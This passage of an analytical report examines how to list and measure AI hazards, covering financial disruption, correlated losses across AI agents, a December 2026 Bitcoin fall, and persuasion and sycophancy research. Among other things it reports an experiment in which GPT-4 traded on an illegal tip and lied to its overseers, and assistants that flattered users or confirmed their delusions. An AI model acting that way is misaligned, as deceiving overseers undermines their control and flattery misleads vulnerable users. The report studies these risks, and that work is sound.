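The EU's Code of Practice has a much shorter list of four systemic risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks. A developer worried about agents destabilising a payment system, for example, would have to add that risk itself.

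Chin examines six catastrophic risks. Three are the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the risk from cyber offence, and the risk of sudden loss of control. Chin chose these because AI companies typically test for the relevant capabilities. Chin added gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk because they have different combinations of features and because people increasingly regard them as credible.

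For each risk, Chin draws a flowchart of how the hazard could lead to the event and its consequences, and compares the risk with a historical precedent. Spelling out the steps shows planners several places where they could intervene. At the start of the weapons pathway, for instance, a developer could check who its customers are.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
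- whether the model succeeds or fails at its task
- whether people, an AI or both bring the harm about
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the causes are linear
- whether the harm spills over to outsiders
- whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect

There are 192 possible profiles, given three options for who brings the harm about and two for each other dimension. Many will be impossible or trivial, but six risks can't cover much of the full set, even though Chin marks some dimensions as variable. The ratings are also debatable. Chin rates the harm from weapons as "internalized", meaning it falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity, which is hard to reconcile with an attack on strangers.

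Disaster planners have a far longer catalogue, but it does not include AI. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), which UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC) maintain together, lists 281 hazards, from avalanches to the Zika virus. The entries closest to AI are seven cyber hazards, including malware and phishing, and "financial shock". PreventionWeb's *Financial shock* defines a financial shock as an unexpected disturbance that starts in the financial sector and significantly affects an economy. Its examples of causes include excessive borrowing and an overheated housing market, but not AI.

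The selection rules may explain the gap. According to UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), the original working group included a hazard only if it could affect a community, had measurable components in space and time, and allowed people to act both before and after it struck. The group excluded complex human activities that do not reduce to a limited set of hazards, and underlying drivers of risk such as climate change. AI could plausibly fall under either exclusion.

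The treatment of tsunamis suggests another reason to leave AI out. The original list had a separate tsunami entry for each kind of trigger, such as an earthquake or a volcanic eruption. UNDRR and ISC merged them because, for the people who use the list, a tsunami is the same whatever triggers it. By that reasoning, a phishing email written by an AI would count as phishing, and a market crash caused by trading agents would count as a financial shock.

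This makes sense for people exposed to the hazard, because a coastal town needs the same evacuation route whatever caused the flood. It makes less sense for anyone who can act on the trigger, which is impossible with an earthquake but possible for a developer who can withdraw a model. The list could still change, since UNDRR and ISC left room in the numbering for new entries and recommend that future reviews look for emerging hazards.

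### Why nobody can show that a list is complete

According to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations took part in the latest revision of the hazard list. Even so, nobody could prove that its 281 entries cover every hazard, and several features of AI make it even harder to prove that a list of AI hazards is complete.

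General-purpose models have no fixed list of abilities. Their developers do not choose each ability separately, and users discover new ones after release. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that failing to make a model do something does not show that it can't, because the testers may not have tried the right way. The system around the model also changes. The bank could make its finished hazard list out of date within days by connecting the agent to another database.

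Counting the entries doesn't help, because they overlap. An assessor using PRA for AI could find the planted letter under data management, cybersecurity or privacy. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately allow this overlap so that a hazard missed under one heading may be found under another. This is sensible when searching for hazards, but anyone adding up the risks has to merge the duplicates first.

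Entries also differ in how general they are. Chin has one entry for cyber offence, while UNDRR and ISC have seven cyber hazards, and a security engineer could divide any of those into dozens of techniques. A list can always cover every hazard if its entries are vague enough, but an entry such as "the AI system causes harm" gives the bank nothing to act on. UNDRR and ISC faced this problem with landslides, of which geologists distinguish at least 19 kinds, and wrote a general entry for the kinds that do not have their own.

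Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a search has missed, which software engineers have used to estimate the number of undiscovered bugs. Suppose two teams examine the payment agent separately. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 50 may be about half of all the hazards, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the teams have listed 70, so by this estimate about 30 remain to be found.

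But the calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams that have read the same papers will overlook the same things, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. The teams also have to agree on when two entries describe the same hazard. The method can therefore show that a list is incomplete, but an estimate that few hazards are missing is only weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

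The hardest hazards to list are those that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. For example, UNDRR and ISC gave ammonium nitrate its own entry in their hazard list because of the number and scale of past explosions, and dropped the entry for phosphine, a toxic gas, because its accidents had been smaller. This is a reasonable way to choose among chemicals with long accident records, but it can't identify a kind of AI accident that has never happened.

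Economists use "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues argue that advanced AI is worse because people can't list the possible events either. Probability theory requires distinct events that somebody can describe. Kaplan and Garrick's category for scenarios nobody has thought of covers whatever a list leaves out, but it doesn't determine how much probability an assessor should assign to those scenarios.

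Medicine once had a similar difficulty. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to develop the standard vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that now let regulators count the harms of drugs. Because doctors already know what liver damage looks like, they can concentrate on how often a new drug causes it.

### Stories for underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to enlarge the list without waiting for disasters. They divide possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. One group writes detailed narratives of catastrophes, which moves events from the first category to the second. Insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each narrative. Decision-makers combine the results into summary figures, and the process repeats.

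The exercise is modelled on a request that American insurers received under a federal terrorism insurance programme. The request describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. It gives the wind's speed and direction and the districts under the plume. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

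A narrative of this kind gives an underwriter something to put into a standard insurance model, which Carpenter and colleagues use as their starting point:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total loss up to that time. Suppose the underwriters judge that an AI disaster like one described in a narrative would happen once every 50 years on average and cost $2 billion. This would add $40 million a year to the expected loss, while an analyst who used only past events would add nothing for it.

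Underwriting can also lower an estimate, for example by showing that a frightening story needs five unlikely steps in a row. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency. They conclude from a mathematical version of the scheme that the groups should work on several kinds of risk in parallel and that the writers and underwriters should stay independent of each other. Independence seems especially important because people who have spent weeks making a story plausible are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. The narratives should also include causes and possible countermeasures.

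However, the Atlanta precedent supports only half of the proposal, because insurers were asked to estimate what the bomb would cost them but not how likely it was. That cost was also unusually easy to estimate, because insurers know which buildings and workers they cover in each district. They have no comparable record of which businesses would suffer if a widely used AI agent failed.

Adding detail to a story makes its losses easier to estimate but makes it less likely to happen exactly as written, while often making it feel more likely. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner on a particular Tuesday is practically nil, so underwriters have to price a family of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide how wide that family is. For AI disasters, this brings back the problem of overlapping entries. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that their process cannot eliminate deep ambiguity.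 However many catastrophes the writers describe, there will be others that nobody has imagined.

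## Financial disruption as a hazard

Lists of AI risks often include financial disruption, usually without a definition. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) is typical. It sorts the risks described in 86 papers into 13 categories and places instability in the financial system under "Economy", next to job losses, wealth inequality and labour exploitation. An assessor could not tell from such an entry whether an hour without card payments counts, or only a crash that wipes out pensions. A usable entry needs to specify an event, a measure of its intensity and a period over which to measure it.

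Uuk and colleagues note that people in finance use "systemic risk" for the possible collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures, while the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm to society. A banking supervisor and an AI developer could therefore agree that a risk is systemic but mean different things.

### Four routes to disruption

AI could disrupt finance in at least four ways. Many firms' models could trade alike, or a provider that many firms rely on could fail. Criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack banks and payment systems, and fraudsters could use it to deceive people on a large scale. The table uses "hazard" in Guide 51's sense of a potential source of harm. A regulator could reasonably choose other measures and windows.

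| Route | Hazard | Hazardous event | Intensity measure | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar trading | Many firms' agents tend to sell on the same signal | They sell together and overwhelm the buyers | Percentage fall in price, and how much of it reverses | Minutes to one trading day |
| Shared provider | Many banks depend on one model that can fail | The model stops working or starts giving wrong answers | Hours of outage, weighted by the share of payments affected | Hours to days |
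| Attack | An AI system can find and exploit flaws in banks' software | An attacker uses it to break into a payment system | Hours of outage; value of payments stolen or altered | From the break-in until the bank restores service |
| Fraud | An AI system can impersonate customers and suppliers | Fraudsters use it against many accounts | Money lost, after recoveries | A month or a quarter |

The time window matters most for trading. Suppose 40 funds use agents built on the same model, and all the agents interpret a central bank's announcement as a reason to sell bonds. The price falls 8% in ten minutes and recovers by the close. Daily closing prices would barely change, but anyone who sold at the bottom would have lost 8%. An 8% fall over three months probably reflects news about the economy. The reversal helps distinguish the two cases, because a price that fell for good reason would tend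 to stay down.

Hours of outage measure only one way a shared provider can fail. A six-hour outage that stops 30% of a country's payments is easy to time and compare with others. But a faulty update could make the model approve payments it should have held, without causing an outage. The assessor therefore also needs a count of wrong decisions made between the update and the discovery of the fault.

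An attacker chooses when to strike, for example on the day most companies pay wages, so an average day's payments are a poor guide to the damage. The amount stolen can also be a poor guide, because an attacker could make a lot of money without stealing from any account. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) point out that someone might create market stress deliberately because it is profitable for those who know about it in advance.

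Fraud may not become disruption at any single moment. The payment agent described earlier lost three payments in a month. If 1,000 banks used the same agent with the same results, they would lose 3,000 payments a month, or $60 million at $20,000 each. Each bank would notice at most three small losses, and only someone who added up the figures for all the banks would find the pattern. Most people would still call this crime rather than disruption. One sensible threshold is when fraud makes banks change the service itself, for instance by suspending instant payments.

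Danielsson and Uthemann instead identify four channels: malicious use, misinformed reliance on AI where data are scarce, AI objectives that do not match those of the people in charge, and dependence on a few dominant vendors. They illustrate mismatched objectives with an experiment in which GPT-4, after being told that insider trading was unacceptable, traded on an illegal tip and lied to its human overseers.

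These channels mostly explain why something goes wrong, while the routes in the table describe how it reaches the financial system. Malicious use can lead to an attack or fraud, and reliance on a few vendors can lead to similar trading or a provider failure. An assessor who put all eight channels and routes on one list would describe many of the same disasters twice.

### Where the causal chain is cut

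Even one route can produce duplicates, because one assessor may classify as a hazard what another classifies as a harm. Suppose a provider sends out a faulty update, the banks' payment agents stop working, and payments halt for a day. Suppliers awaiting payment miss payroll, and some become insolvent. Meanwhile, a rumour spreads that one of the banks has run out of cash.

| Who is assessing | Hazard | What is exposed | Harm |
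|---|---|---|---|
| The AI provider | The faulty update | Banks and their payment systems | The payment outage |
| A lender to small businesses | The payment outage | Suppliers waiting for money | Missed wages and insolvencies |
| A banking supervisor | The rumour | A banking system already disrupted by the outage | A run on the bank |

The disruption is the harm in the first row, the hazard in the second and the condition of the exposed system in the third. Each description is reasonable for the person who uses it, but combining them in one risk register causes problems.

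If the faulty update has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost suppliers $50 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A register that lists "AI provider failure", "payment outage" and "supplier insolvency" separately, at $1 million each, would total $3 million for a single chain of events.

The simplest remedy is to count losses at one point in the chain and group them by cause. If other faults, such as a flood in a data centre, have a separate 3% chance of causing the same outage, the expected loss from outages is about $2.5 million a year, including $1 million from AI. The register then needs one entry for the outage, with two causes listed under it.

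Insurers have a commercial reason to identify AI's role in a loss. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that AI might be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed or part of the background. A fake video of an executive ordering a transfer could lead to a claim under a crime policy or a cyber policy. A bank that counted on both policies would overestimate its protection, and it might have none if both insurers excluded AI.

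### What financial authorities have measured

Financial authorities have discussed all four routes. In a November 2024 report on AI's implications for financial stability, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, identified dependence on outside providers, correlated markets, cyber attacks and poorly governed models as the main vulnerabilities. It also warned that generative AI could increase fraud.

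The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in Britain in 2024 and received just under 120 responses. Three quarters of the firms used AI, and another 10% planned to within three years. Outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all model providers named, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of all cloud providers named. Firms described 55% of uses as involving some automated decision-making, but only 2% as fully autonomous.

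These figures show that firms share suppliers, which is a condition for two of the routes. They do not measure how many payments would stop if one of those suppliers failed, because a firm that uses a model to summarise meetings counts the same as one that uses it to approve transfers. The survey also took place before agents became common. In October 2025, the FSB reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI adoption and lacked comparable data.

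The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that exchange-traded funds that use AI to pick investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. The AI-driven funds also traded more in the turmoil of March 2020, but this is at most weak evidence of herding, because almost everyone traded more that month. None of these figures measures a market crash or payment outage that AI caused.

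### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

Reliance on a few providers can cause many banks to suffer losses at once. If 100 banks each use a different model, a fault in one model harms one bank and the others can absorb the shock, but if they all use the same model, one fault can reach every bank. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) describe this mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that presents their own views and not those of the Federal Reserve, where they work.

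A simple version needs only the variance of an average. Suppose there are n agents. Each one's yearly loss has variance σ², and any two agents' losses have correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the losses move in lockstep. The variance of the total loss is the sum of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the total by n to get the average loss divides its variance by n²:

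Var(average loss) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is. The variance therefore falls only to ρσ², however many agents there are. For agents whose individual losses have a standard deviation of $1,000, the standard deviation of the average loss is as follows:

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 |
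|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $316 | $381 | $608 |
| 256 | $63 | $232 | $550 |
| No limit | $0 | $224 | $548 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 agents to 256 barely reduces the variability of the average loss. The table also understates the problem for anyone who has to cover the total loss rather than the average. For 256 agents, the standard deviation of the total loss is $16,000 if the losses are uncorrelated and about $141,000 if the correlation is 0.3.

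Nagaraj and Lee prove their own result for expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. In their model, each agent has losses of its own and also suffers from a common shock, which either hits the whole fleet or does not happen. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss approaches

Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

where M is the size of the shock for each agent, p is its probability, μ is the average of the agents' own losses, and τ is 0.99 for the worst 1%. The formula applies when p is no greater than 1 − τ.

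Suppose the shock costs each agent $1,000 and has a 0.5% chance of striking in a given year, and the agents' own losses average $50 a year. The expected loss is $55 a year per agent. The expected shortfall is $1,000 × 0.005/0.01 + $50 = $550 per agent, because the shock strikes in half of the worst 1% of years. Without the shock, the expected shortfall of a very large fleet would fall to $50 per agent.

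This version shows how the simpler one can mislead. If the agents' own losses have a standard deviation of $1,000, a shock this rare produces a correlation of only about 0.005. The variance formula then gives a floor of about $71, which looks harmless. Ten years of data would probably not include the shock, so an analyst might conclude that the agents were independent. Low past correlations are therefore weak evidence that a shared model is safe.

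In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, a single agent needs $2,245 of capital to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, each needs $153, which is much closer to the expected loss of $59. If the 256 agents share a model, each needs $782, about five times as much. But Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters to illustrate the effect and did not estimate them from real deployments. They describe the figures as "existence proofs of structure", so the factor of five is not a forecast.

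Another result from the simulation is perhaps more useful to supervisors. Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between agents from 0.55 to 0.80, and this did not breach any of the limits they had set for a single agent's session. A bank that tests only its own agent, however thoroughly, would miss the change too, so somebody has to look at agents across banks.

The size of the correlation in practice remains an open question. Two banks can run the same model and still fail on different days if their instructions, data and checks differ, and different models trained on similar data can make the same mistake on the same day. The number of banks that share a provider is therefore only a rough proxy for the correlation between their losses. Nagaraj and Lee leave open how to estimate their quantities from real data.

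They also find that using different models may not be enough when agents react to one another. If each agent passes on half of its peers' average loss, a common shock does twice as much damage. In a large fleet with no common shock, a constant reaction of this kind raises the average loss but does not create extra risk in the worst years. But if agents defer to one another more under stress, their losses rise together even when they share no model. This fits the trading route well, since every agent can react to a falling price. Separating the groups in which agents interact would reduce the risk, but buying models from different suppliers would not.

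Nagaraj and Lee model an attack that spreads from agent to agent. If each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. If each infects two on average, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups limits the outbreak to about 20% of the fleet if the attacker starts in only one group, but an attacker able to start in all four could still reach 80%.

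Insurers depend on losses being largely independent, and they have noticed that shared AI models could undermine this. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public materials rather than the contracts. Of the threats that ordinary private insurance handles badly, they consider only dependence on a few foundation models to be new. They cite an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that affected many customers at once.

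### A hard case: Bitcoin in December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, Bitcoin lost about a quarter of its value amid fears that AI had found a way to break the cryptography protecting it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. An assessor could easily record the episode as a financial disruption caused by AI, and perhaps blame the statement for it.

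Given its timing, the statement cannot have caused the main fall. On Wednesday 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, citing discoveries by AI companies. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports that Bitcoin was down about 13% the next morning and traded as low as $50,926. 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese article based on coverage by the cryptocurrency site CoinDesk, reports that it later fell to about $41,400.

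After the joint statement on Saturday, Bitcoin's price rose to about $44,600. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that it had lost that gain by mid-afternoon.

The AI findings could still have caused the fall through the NSA's warning. The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), confirms that the government was referring to the two companies' discoveries. It adds that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) reports that stocks were flat and gold rose on the day of the first big fall, which suggests a cause specific to cryptocurrency. The head of research at the investment firm CoinShares attributed that day's selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptographic security.

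Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, reports other pressures on Bitcoin: a $6.3 billion hack of the exchange Binance in October, uncertainty about US regulation and expectations of tighter monetary policy. Investors also withdrew a record $6.2 billion from Bitcoin funds in November, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls as Quantum-Security Concerns Meet Leverage and Liquidity Strain* (2026). These pressures help explain why the price was already weak, but not why it fell 13% on the morning after the warning.

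Borrowing made the fall steeper. When the price drops far enough, exchanges automatically close the positions of traders who have bet with borrowed money, and those sales push the price down further. 凤凰网 reported that exchanges closed more than $4.48 billion of positions across cryptocurrency markets in 24 hours, including $3.66 billion in bets on rising prices.

A rumour may also have contributed. The investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to solve the relevant mathematical problems as efficiently as quantum computers. Two senior OpenAI researchers denied it, and no public evidence showed that AI had broken Bitcoin's cryptography. Some traders were therefore probably reacting to a false claim about AI.

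The most likely explanation is that news of an AI finding set off the fall and that borrowing amplified it. No AI system is known to have stolen coins or started the selling. If a human mathematician had found the same weaknesses and the NSA had issued the same warning, traders would presumably have sold too. The episode therefore fits none of the four routes.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident could still include this case, because it counts indirect harm. An assessor who wants to keep such cases should add a fifth route for them, news about AI, because they need different remedies. Safeguards on a trading agent would not have helped here, but limits on borrowing might have. Clearer announcements might also have helped, since the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on the same day that it and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

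Whether the fall was a "disruption" depends on the measure. Bitcoin's price fell about 25% in a week, which would meet almost any threshold for shares or bonds, but Bitcoin is far more volatile. There were no reported payment outages or known thefts that used the weaknesses. The disaster planners' definition of a financial shock requires a significant effect on an economy, and flat stock prices on 3 December suggest there wasn't one.

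The case also involves a less obvious kind of double counting. An analyst at the bank Standard Chartered estimated that about 2 million bitcoins are in wallets whose public keys are already visible. If someone learned to work out private keys from public ones, these coins would be exposed to theft. At $44,600 each, they were worth about $89 billion.

The price fell partly because traders thought theft had become more likely, so it already reflected some of the expected loss to the owners of those 2 million coins. An assessor who listed the possible theft and the fall in price as separate risks and then added them would count that part of the loss twice.

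## Belief shaping as a hazard

Belief shaping means changing what people believe or how firmly they believe it. People started and spread the false rumour about AI that probably led some traders to sell Bitcoin in December 2026, but an AI system can also change beliefs itself, through conversation. Teachers, doctors and newspapers shape beliefs every day, and assessors don't treat accurate textbooks as hazards, so they need a way to tell which belief shaping could do harm.

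### Four ways to change a belief

Suppose a retired customer asks the chatbot on her bank's website whether to move her savings into a share fund. Any of four mechanisms could leave her believing that the money would be safe there:

- In persuasion by argument, the chatbot gives her the fund's past returns and explains why share prices have usually recovered after a fall.
- Manipulation bypasses her judgement. The chatbot says that the offer ends tonight and that a caring grandmother would not hesitate, so she decides before she has thought about it.
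- In a confident error, the chatbot says that the state guarantees the fund in the same way as a savings account. This is wrong, but the chatbot puts it as flatly as the bank's opening hours.
- Flattery confirms what she already thinks. She remarks that she has always had a feel for the markets, and the chatbot agrees that her instincts are exceptional.

A remedy for one mechanism may do nothing about another. For example, fact-checking the chatbot would catch the false guarantee but not the praise, and a ban on high-pressure selling would cover the invented deadline but not an honest mistake. Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, can arise unintentionally because developers often train models on people's ratings of responses, and people tend to like agreement.

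### Five tests for harm

Falsehood, lack of consent, bypassed reasoning, harm to the believer and scale are possible tests for separating harmful belief shaping from teaching, but each misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones.

| Test | A harmful case it misses | A harmless case it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is false | The chatbot says only true things about the fund and leaves out the 5% exit fee | A physics teacher tells beginners that electrons circle the nucleus like planets |
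| The person did not agree to the influence | A man asks a chatbot to confirm that his neighbours are spying on him, and it does | A bank's app interrupts a transfer to warn that the recipient is probably a fraudster |
| The influence bypassed the person's reasoning | The customer reasons carefully from figures that the chatbot made up | A chatbot's calm tone helps someone in a panic to accept that help is on the way |
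| The believer is worse off | A landlord comes to believe that he can ignore fire regulations, and saves money | A patient learns of a serious illness and is miserable |
| Many people are affected | A chatbot convinces one air traffic controller that an alarm is faulty | Millions of people learn the correct date of an election |

Falsehood is the easiest of the five to check, but many of the beliefs that worry people are opinions on questions such as whether a government should raise a tax. A fact-checker can assess only the claims made in support of those opinions.

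Small distortions can add up at scale. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe "epistemic erosion", in which AI-generated content makes it increasingly hard to tell truth from fiction. They point out that this can happen without any single AI system behaving badly. An assessor who examined one chatbot at a time could therefore miss it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, combine several of these ideas in one definition. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts in ways that do not fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking the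 economy above nature, or draft a public comment that fails to express what they think.

This definition works well for teaching. Sharma and colleagues do not count a change in behaviour as disempowering in itself, nor do they count deference to an expert or the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars once people have GPS. However, the definition covers only the person in the conversation. A landlord who knows the fire regulations, cares only about money and uses an AI system to help evade the regulations is fully empowered by this definition, even though the tenants are in danger.

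None of the five tests works as a definition, but an assessor can avoid the problem by using Guide 51's vocabulary. If harm means injury or damage, a false belief is usually a step towards harm rather than harm itself. The assessor can then describe a hazardous event that links a belief to an action, for example "the chatbot says that an unguaranteed fund is guaranteed, and a customer moves her savings because of it". A bank could define that event, look for it and count it, and an accurate textbook would not cause it.

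Some people would object that manipulation wrongs a person even if no loss follows, and they would have to add damage to someone's autonomy to the list of harms. The approach also works poorly for slow changes. If millions of people came to trust elections slightly less over ten years, there would be no single event to count.

### Experiments on persuasion

The most precise measurements of how far chatbots can shift opinions come from studies in which researchers told the chatbot to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told which side to argue, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine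 minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The persuasive effect, the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, averaged 9.4 percentage points across the conditions tested. The result would be the same whether everyone moved by 9.4 points or a tenth of people moved by 94 and the rest did not move.

A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

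In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant added only about 0.4 points of persuasion, although many people had expected AI persuasion to work by tailoring messages to each person. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which canvassers draw out people's own experiences, are both techniques from the psychology of persuasion, and both did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

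The models also made more errors when they made more claims. Another language model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

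The models' errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than the source of their persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that developers could make a persuasive model more accurate without making it less useful to honest campaigners, but also that fact-checking may do little to limit persuasion.

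A year later, some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters to argue for British policy positions by text. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Most of the debaters returned for a second experiment after about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

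| Who did the persuading | Shift compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

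The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly their speed and reply length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost at once. The model was just as capable under the limits, so a test of the model alone would not have predicted the result. A company could change how persuasive its chatbot is by halving the length of its replies, without retraining the model.

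This result also shows why "bypassed reasoning" is hard to apply. People may have changed their minds because they received more evidence per minute, which is how argument should work, or because they received more claims than anyone could check in the time and gave up resisting. AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. That fits both explanations, since people who know less have more to learn and are less able to spot a bad claim.

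Neither set of experiments measured harm. The models argued for whichever position the researchers assigned, and a donation to Save the Children is presumably a good outcome. Participants were also paid. In the 2025 experiments, they could have stopped after two exchanges and on average continued for seven, but it is unclear how many people would sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot in their own time.

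### Ordinary conversations

Real conversations show what AI systems do when nobody has told them to persuade. Sharma and McCain, of Anthropic, and two outside researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

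The most relevant scale measures "reality distortion potential". A conversation is mild if the assistant leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected, moderate if it supports a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or invents information. Severe cases accounted for 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

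Flattery was the most common mechanism of distortion. In some conversations the assistant used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse a user's belief that relatives, colleagues and intelligence services were conspiring against them. False precision was second, with the assistant giving specific answers to questions nobody can answer, such as the probability that a former partner will return. Invented facts were less common. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, often because users came back for more confirmation.

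Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This is a serious problem for the consent test, since these users wanted what they got. It also means that developers who train models on such ratings may reinforce flattery.

A conversation with the potential to distort a user's beliefs may not actually do so. The researchers could not see what users believed before or after a conversation, so they looked for signs such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, and of actions that went against the user's own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so. Dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% of conversations rated severe would not give the share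 of severe cases that led to a real change in belief, because the researchers also looked for these signs in moderate cases.

The figures also depend heavily on the model that did the rating. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater could label every moderate case as severe and still meet it. Rare categories are especially sensitive to such mistakes. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. The screening step leads to undercounting instead, because it discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

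The rate also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A company that sells a coding assistant and one that sells a companion chatbot should therefore not use the same rate, even if both products run on the same model.

### Rules on harmful manipulation

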